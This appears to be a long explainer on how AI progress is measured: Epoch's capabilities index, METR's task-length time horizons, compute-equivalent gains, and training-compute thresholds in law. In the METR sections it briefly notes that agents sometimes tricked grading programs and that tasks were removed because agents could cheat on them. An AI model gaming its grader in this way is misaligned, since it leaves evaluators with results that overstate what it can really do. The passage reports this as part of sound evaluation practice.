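The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives every test-taker four abilities, which the lab calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability model did, by a margin about thirty times its uncertainty. Part of this improvement must come from the human test-takers, whom a single scale was bound to misplace, so the improvement for AI models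 alone is probably smaller.

Estimating four abilities also takes more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities until the lab added assumptions. One was that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, which is awkward to assume when measuring progress, even as a weak assumption that the data can override. With all the assumptions in place, four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently from the rest.

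A single number summarises AI models' scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues' index explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham, analysing nearly the same data, called this second dimension "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

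When models have different strengths, the mix of tests affects which one ranks higher. Suppose model A is 10 points better than model B at mathematics and 10 points worse at coding. With five equally informative tests of each subject, they tie. If others then publish five more coding tests, B leads by 3.3 points, although neither model has changed. This can happen without anyone intending it. Lewis objects that benchmark makers design their tests around current models, and coding is easy to grade and commercially important.

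The ECI has no built-in protection against double-counting, because it uses each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as one result, so splitting MMLU in half would give it about twice the weight without adding any new answers. Something similar already happens when a benchmark gets a sequel. The index includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Epoch is more careful with FrontierMath, counting only the corrected score when a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a problem set.

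Developers can also raise scores by training for the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. Developers may also cherry-pick the results they report, so Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

### Epoch AI's own work as a check

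The best check on the index is to test models on a kind of task it doesn't contain. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a person's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which is consistent with their similar scores on the ECI.

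They stopped agreeing a month later. Hong tested the successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were nearly tied at the top of the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. A gap of that size would correspond to about 4 ECI points if the work tasks had ARC-AGI's slope, and about 11 if they had WeirdML's shallower slope.

One benchmark that doesn't fit the index doesn't discredit it, because the index often mispredicts individual benchmarks. People also graded these tasks by hand, and the work of a single research organisation may suit one company's models. But the comparison with October is harder to dismiss. If the tasks and the grading stayed the same, OpenAI's flagship gained nothing on them between the two rounds while its ECI rose by several points. Hong and colleagues suggest that this kind of gap arises because benchmarks mostly contain tasks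 that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

Benchmarks based on real work aren't neutral either, because somebody has to choose the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and criticised other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their tasks, nine days after Epoch had put it 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

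## Task length in human working hours

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, it has a unit that people use outside AI.

### How METR calculates it

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, the square root of their product, while the ordinary average is 5.) If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade.

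Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, working as an agent with tools. People check suspicious runs in case the agent tricked the grading program instead of doing the job. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's predicted chance of success, and β is a slope that determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely.

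This is the S-curve from earlier sections, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty directly by timing people on each task, whereas Epoch has to infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

For example, suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon is halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at two hours. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, while the tasks get 16 times longer, so the slope is 1. The curve then predicts a success rate of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, on one-hour tasks.

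METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the example, this is half an hour. With a slope of 0.5 it would be 7.5 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in the length of task they can do reliably. In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.53.

The two horizons are not fully independent. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model's new successes on very long tasks can flatten the whole curve and shorten its 80% horizon.

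### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might need only one or two hours for a task that takes a person eight.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when the model had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives a model the same kind of job every day may therefore see it succeed nearly always or nearly never.

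METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The number also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can grade, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

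### The suite fills up

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

By the end of that year, the leading models had reached task lengths for which METR had little data. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) complained that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and that their topics were public. A developer that trained its models on similar problems could lengthen their time horizons considerably, perhaps without intending to.

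In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because they had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or because agents could cheat on them. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and used estimates for the rest.

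The horizons of existing models moved, too:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were inside the old confidence intervals, so each change on its own could have been noise. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on version 1.1. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different trend.

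This was a rebasing, and METR handled it fairly well. It kept the original estimates online and published old and new values side by side. But it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The trend line back to 2019 combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. Its doubling time remained about 196 days, but that is weak evidence that the new suite would have shown the same long-run trend, because nobody reran the earliest models.

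The next revision, in March 2026, cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, a common statistical precaution called regularization, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too long. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. Opus 4.5's horizon has now been estimated at 289, 320 and 293 minutes, although the model never changed.

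METR's March note on its modelling assumptions, by Alexander Barry, gives another example of how the shape of the curve affects the horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When Barry changed those failures to successes for every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better record because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.

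A few tasks also had a large effect on the estimate. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Barry thinks these scores are probably legitimate, not the result of leaked answers, and that the drop shows how noisy the horizon has become. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems like these.

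Forecasters had not expected models to saturate the suite so quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that estimate literally because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

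In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which is 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR could therefore hardly have used the suite to distinguish Mythos from a model released half a year later. The suite could still show that Mythos had passed a limit of, say, four hours.

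### The November 2026 update

In response, METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks of up to 200 hours to the suite and gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The central estimate means growth by a factor of about 10 a year, and the ends of the interval mean factors of about 52 and 5.5. The update is therefore much stronger evidence that progress is fast than evidence of its exact rate.

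*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Cotra's January forecast therefore proved too low before the year ended.

Longer tasks extend the scale, but it is harder to measure how long people take to do them. Timing four people on one 200-hour task would take 800 hours of skilled work, and some of them would probably give up. METR would have to pay for this for every task of that length. Estimates are much cheaper, but on shorter tasks, where Barry could compare them with measured times, about one in five was off by more than a factor of four. With a fourfold error, a task labelled 200 hours could actually take 50 hours or 800.

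For the update, METR also tested skills that software can't easily grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason for these weak results is that developers can train models by trial and error more easily when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, than when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

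Someone who reads a week-long horizon as a week of research is assuming that judgement improves along with coding, and METR's exercises give some reason to doubt that. The exercises don't show that judgement has stopped improving, because we can't tell from a result like "none were useful" whether the designs were better than last year's.

OpenAI's records of real work suggest a much shorter horizon. Applying METR's formula to the October success rates given earlier, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. If the curve holds for much shorter tasks, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

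Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

Naam has a good case about current ability against anyone who reads the chart as a guide to delegation, though METR has long warned against reading it that way. The ratios are rough, partly because the long horizons in the comparison are extrapolated from ECI scores rather than measured by METR. People also give agents some impossible or badly described tasks, while METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite.

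Naam's claim about speed is harder to judge because neither OpenAI's internal horizon nor METR's suite cleanly measures how fast AI is getting better at research. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, but researchers were changing which tasks they handed over. If they gave agents harder tasks of the same estimated length as the agents improved, the internal horizon would understate their progress. METR's suite can exaggerate progress if developers train mostly on tasks that software can grade.

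### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that these two steps were not equally hard for AI. Lewis's objection that hours are a poor scale for capability would apply even if they were equally hard.

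METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Two statisticians reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without that assumption. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve that can follow bends in the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

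Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 0.3 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 1 unit between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If models improve by 0.1 units a month, they take three months to get through the first range and ten to get through the second. METR's chart would show progress slowing to less than a third of its former speed, even though the models had improved at a constant rate.

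The new method predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method did, on all 12 accuracy measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves. The exponential trend also holds under the new method, but the amount that a doubling in 2023 adds to a total changes.

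Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't use minutes. Oddly, when they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore work better as a measure of ability than as a literal measure of time. This gives some support to shash42's suspicion that the horizon adds little to ordinary benchmark accuracy, but readers can still use a label in hours to get some idea of what kind of task a model can do.

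The straight line could also fail for very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason for it to continue beyond the longest tasks in version 1.1, and that the curve might turn flat or steep there. Their paper came out a month before METR added its 200-hour tasks. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in the models will lengthen their horizons sharply, while a steep rise in difficulty would make steady progress look like a stall.

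In other fields, human time may not predict difficulty well enough to be useful. METR itself found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and they suggest that robotics may need a different unit.

The data are even less useful for forecasting. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the version 1.1 horizons. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different predictions. Analysts also disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons, which matter more to anyone who wants to rely on a model, are too long or too short. Moss argues that they are about ten times too long, while most of the alternatives in Barry's note would make them longer.

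### Whether the human hour is fixed

The human times taken as given so far depend on which expert does the task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to an online collection of mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that the resulting horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts, so they aren't fixed properties of the model.

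METR's outside experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are skilled but new to the project, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. METR's own engineers did some of the tasks about ten times faster than the outside experts. If that ratio held for every task, a ten-hour horizon based on the experts' times would be a one-hour horizon based on the engineers' times.

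An error like this changes the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. Suppose every human time is twice what it should be. Then every model's horizon is too, and a measured rise from 1 hour to 8 hours should be a rise from half an hour to 4 hours. Both are three doublings over the same period.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data in November, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's experts are systematically faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

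METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which can understate a task's length because people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. Suppose four experts try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 8 hours, and METR records the geometric mean, 4 hours. If the two who gave up would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean of all four times is 8 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

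Barry's note describes an error in the opposite direction. About one in five attempts takes more than three times as long as the task's true length, or less than a third as long. Tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest in the suite, so the longest labels are probably too long, and so are the horizons of the best models. Correcting this might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The two corrections are about the same size and could largely cancel out, although nobody has yet estimated them together.

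Errors in the human task times leave the doubling time unchanged only if they affect short and long tasks by the same factor. ErnestScribbler suggests this may not hold, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger experts, and has asked METR for the data to check. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the experts on the 12-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on the 4-minute tasks, the slower experts would have needed 24 hours for the long tasks. The rise would then be 8.5 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. Using estimated times for long tasks and measured times for short ones could also distort the doubling time, in either direction.

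For tracking total change, the number of doublings since a fixed date is among the more reliable figures in the field, at least up to the task lengths for which METR has timed people. A limit stated in hours is less reliable. If a rule requires action at a horizon of 40 hours, an error by a factor of 2.3 could trigger the action at a true horizon of 17 hours or delay it until 92 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is almost five months early or late.

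The amount of work a person does in an hour may also be changing, because people increasingly work with AI. In METR's fixed-task pilot, people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An evaluator who timed experts using their usual tools would have labelled the same task "eight hours" with Opus 4.6 and "4.4 hours" with Fable 5, so the baseline would shift as the tools changed.

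Measuring task length in the hours that AI-assisted experts need could hide most of the progress. Suppose that each new generation of models doubles the length of task that AI can complete, measured in unaided human hours, and also makes experts 1.8 times faster. Measured in assisted hours, that length grows by a factor of only 2/1.8, or about 1.1, per generation. Ten generations would multiply the unaided length by 1,024 and the assisted length by less than 3.

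Evaluators can avoid this by timing people who work without AI, but such people are getting harder to recruit, as METR found in its productivity study. Programmers may also get slower at unaided work as they lose practice, which would make new tasks look longer than they would have in 2024. METR could check for this by asking new experts to do some of the old tasks without AI and comparing their times with the originals. The old times are still a usable record of what people could do unaided, but they come mostly from tasks that the best models can already complete.

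## Compute-equivalent gains

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Unlike an hour of expert work, an operation doesn't change when people start using AI. Developers improve their models by using more compute and by finding better methods, and researchers can express the value of a better method in terms of compute. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without that method.

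Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the gain over a reference method. If 2026 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2024 methods needed for the same result, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 has an effective compute of 10^27 operations in 2024 terms.

### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning

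The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as giving it a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. A gain of 10% on a mathematics test and one of 10% on a knowledge test aren't comparable, so they converted both into compute, in four steps:

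1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results, without running new experiments, and could usually give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 at factual questions and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 20.

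| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | about 9 on some tests, less on others | none | up to 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human examples and preferences) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

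Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gain counts only training compute, so it leaves out the third technique's use of 200 times as much computing on every question.

### From loss to compute

Prediction loss (the average error in guessing text) gives the cleanest conversion. It tends to fall with compute along a curve of this form:

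loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The floor is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, and the rest is the reducible loss. Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by 10%. To get the same cut from compute alone, a developer would need k times as much, where k^(−α) = 0.9, so

k = (1/0.9)^(1/α)

k is about 8.2 when α is 0.05 and about 2.9 when α is 0.10, so the same improvement is worth nearly three times as much compute on the first curve as on the second. This gap grows with every further cut. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 and cites others from 0.092 to 0.154, though those come from work that used different data and tokenizers.

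| α | Compute equal to one 10% cut | Compute equal to ten 10% cuts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2 times | 1.4 billion times |
| 0.092 | 3.1 times | 94,000 times |
| 0.10 | 2.9 times | 38,000 times |
| 0.154 | 2.0 times | 940 times |

The unit has no ceiling, because there is always another 10% of the reducible loss to remove, and each cut corresponds to the same factor of compute. Later cuts are harder to measure because they are smaller. If the reducible loss starts at 0.6, the first cut lowers it by 0.06 and the twenty-first by only 0.007.

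Nobody can observe the floor either. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.9 for their text. A fall in loss from 2.5 to 2.44 is then a 10% cut, worth 2.9 times the compute if α is 0.10. With a floor of 1.7 it is a 7.5% cut, worth 2.2 times. (In practice a researcher who moved the floor would refit α as well, which could offset some of the difference.)

### How fast methods improve

Early estimates tracked the compute needed to reach a single level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

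The most quoted recent figure comes from the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues that combined many benchmarks into one capability scale. By Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the reduction over five years would be almost 7,800-fold. The estimate is a residual, meaning the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way.

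A simplified calculation shows how the residual works. Frontier models gained about 0.6 units a year on the paper's scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The calculation also requires knowing how much capability rises with a tenfold increase in compute when methods stay the same. The values below for that rise are invented, and the middle one was chosen to reproduce the sixfold figure.

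| Gain from 10 times the compute | Yearly gain due to compute | Left over for methods | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 13 times |
| 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 4 times |

A modest error in the assumed curve can therefore double the estimate. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better methods make it 6 times as effective each year, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, and better methods account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that their share of overall progress is 60% or 80%.

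### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency is valid only if a better method helps a small model as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the innovations together gave only 7.9. Multiplying gains from separate papers therefore probably overstates the total.

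The gain from switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers grows with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, because their scaling curves have different exponents. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, where the trend for notable models (not just the very best ones) stood in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain. With the other changes, the total gain is 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold. At the smallest scales, progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

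A compute-equivalent gain can grow without any new invention. For example, if an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.05 and a new one has 0.10, and they perform equally well with one unit of compute, the new method's gain grows as compute increases.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

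The new method is the same in every row, and only the budget has grown. Gundlach and colleagues give a case closer to practice, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

This is awkward for anyone who wants a fixed baseline, since an old reference method makes algorithmic progress look fast and a recent one can make it vanish. It matters less for an alarm with a fixed threshold. In the table above, a limit of 1,000 in old-method compute is equivalent to about 32 in new-method compute, so models cross both at the same moment. But a statement such as "methods improved sixfold this year" holds only for the reference method used to measure it.

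In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered exponents that change over time and judged the effect negligible, because including it hardly improved the fit to historical data. But newer models in such data are usually larger too, so it is difficult to separate gains due to the year from gains due to size. The experiments avoid that problem, but their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so results for larger models are extrapolated. The experiments are good evidence that the advantage of transformers grew with scale, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 352.

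*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the case against the simple formula conclusive, at least on the size of the effect. It compares two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If capability is A × T, raising A from 10 to 1,000 always makes a model 100 times better. If capability is min(A, T) × T, an extreme version of dependence on scale, the same increase does nothing for a developer whose T is 10. A sudden improvement in methods would then not raise capability until the developer had more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and they might look for other kinds if compute stopped growing.

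### Where the conversion breaks down

Even at a fixed scale, an enhancement may not have a single compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer's ranged from 1 to over 20 depending on the test, and InstructGPT's from none to over 3,900. More training compute usually improves performance on all kinds of tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic, so a gain of 20 on a mathematics test doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute. Averaging over many benchmarks makes the sixfold yearly figure less erratic, but it still depends on which benchmarks are included.

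The old method could not have produced some abilities with any realistic amount of compute. If α is 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, which is finite but impractical. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate of the gain for several agents that could play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments, because the bare model couldn't do those things. Hernandez and Brown noted the same problem in 2020, writing that such comparisons sometimes give an astronomical number without much meaning. They added that their own figure of 44 might strongly understate progress because it began with an ability that already existed. Compute-equivalent gains are therefore least informative about new abilities, the advances that people most want to measure.

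Checking a gain properly requires training the old method again at a larger scale. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so checking a 20-fold gain at that scale would have cost about $1 billion at the same prices and produced an obsolete model. Researchers instead extrapolate from small runs, which is risky because gains can depend on scale.

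Researchers must also tune the old method as carefully as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Old methods rarely get such careful tuning, so comparisons are likely to overstate the gains from new ones.

### How much compute developers really use

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, speed and the number of chips a company has.

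On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

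In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that the limit covers all of a model's training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, lowered his guess at the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. He also pointed out that the word "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

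Part of his revision concerned the operations themselves, which are not a perfectly stable unit. Chips usually do arithmetic with 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to the less precise 8-bit format can do about twice as many operations in the same chip time.

If estimates of recent compute are too high, estimates of algorithmic progress are probably too low, because less compute produced the same capabilities. Progress of six times a year compounds to a factor of 216 over three years. If the newest models used a third of the compute that outsiders assumed, and the older estimates were right, the factor is 648, or about 8.7 times a year. If the estimates were off by the same factor every year, the growth rate would not change. Kaplan's statement covers only one company's models from one year, so it isn't enough to determine which case is closer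 to the truth.

### Laws that count operations

Several laws use raw training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, since abandoned, set a threshold of 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also used 10^26 when it passed in 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

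According to Kaplan, most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would exclude them, even though some were among the best in the world. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers them.

A threshold like this fixes the number of operations, but the capability that can be reached below it rises as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 takes 1.7 × 10^25 in 2027 and 2.8 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below the European threshold as well. A rule written to catch a certain level of danger would by then miss new models that reach it.

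Improvements made after training widen the gap between raw and effective compute. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 1% on fine-tuning with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the raw total rises to only 5.05 × 10^25, but the effective compute on the tasks that benefit is ten times the original.

The threshold also covers a growing number of models that nobody is worried about, because training budgets keep growing. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that are the problem here.

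backslashN fears that international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters may no longer work if small, unmonitored clusters are enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. This is a fair reply, but it won't hold for long, because methods that improve sixfold a year become another three times as efficient in about seven months.

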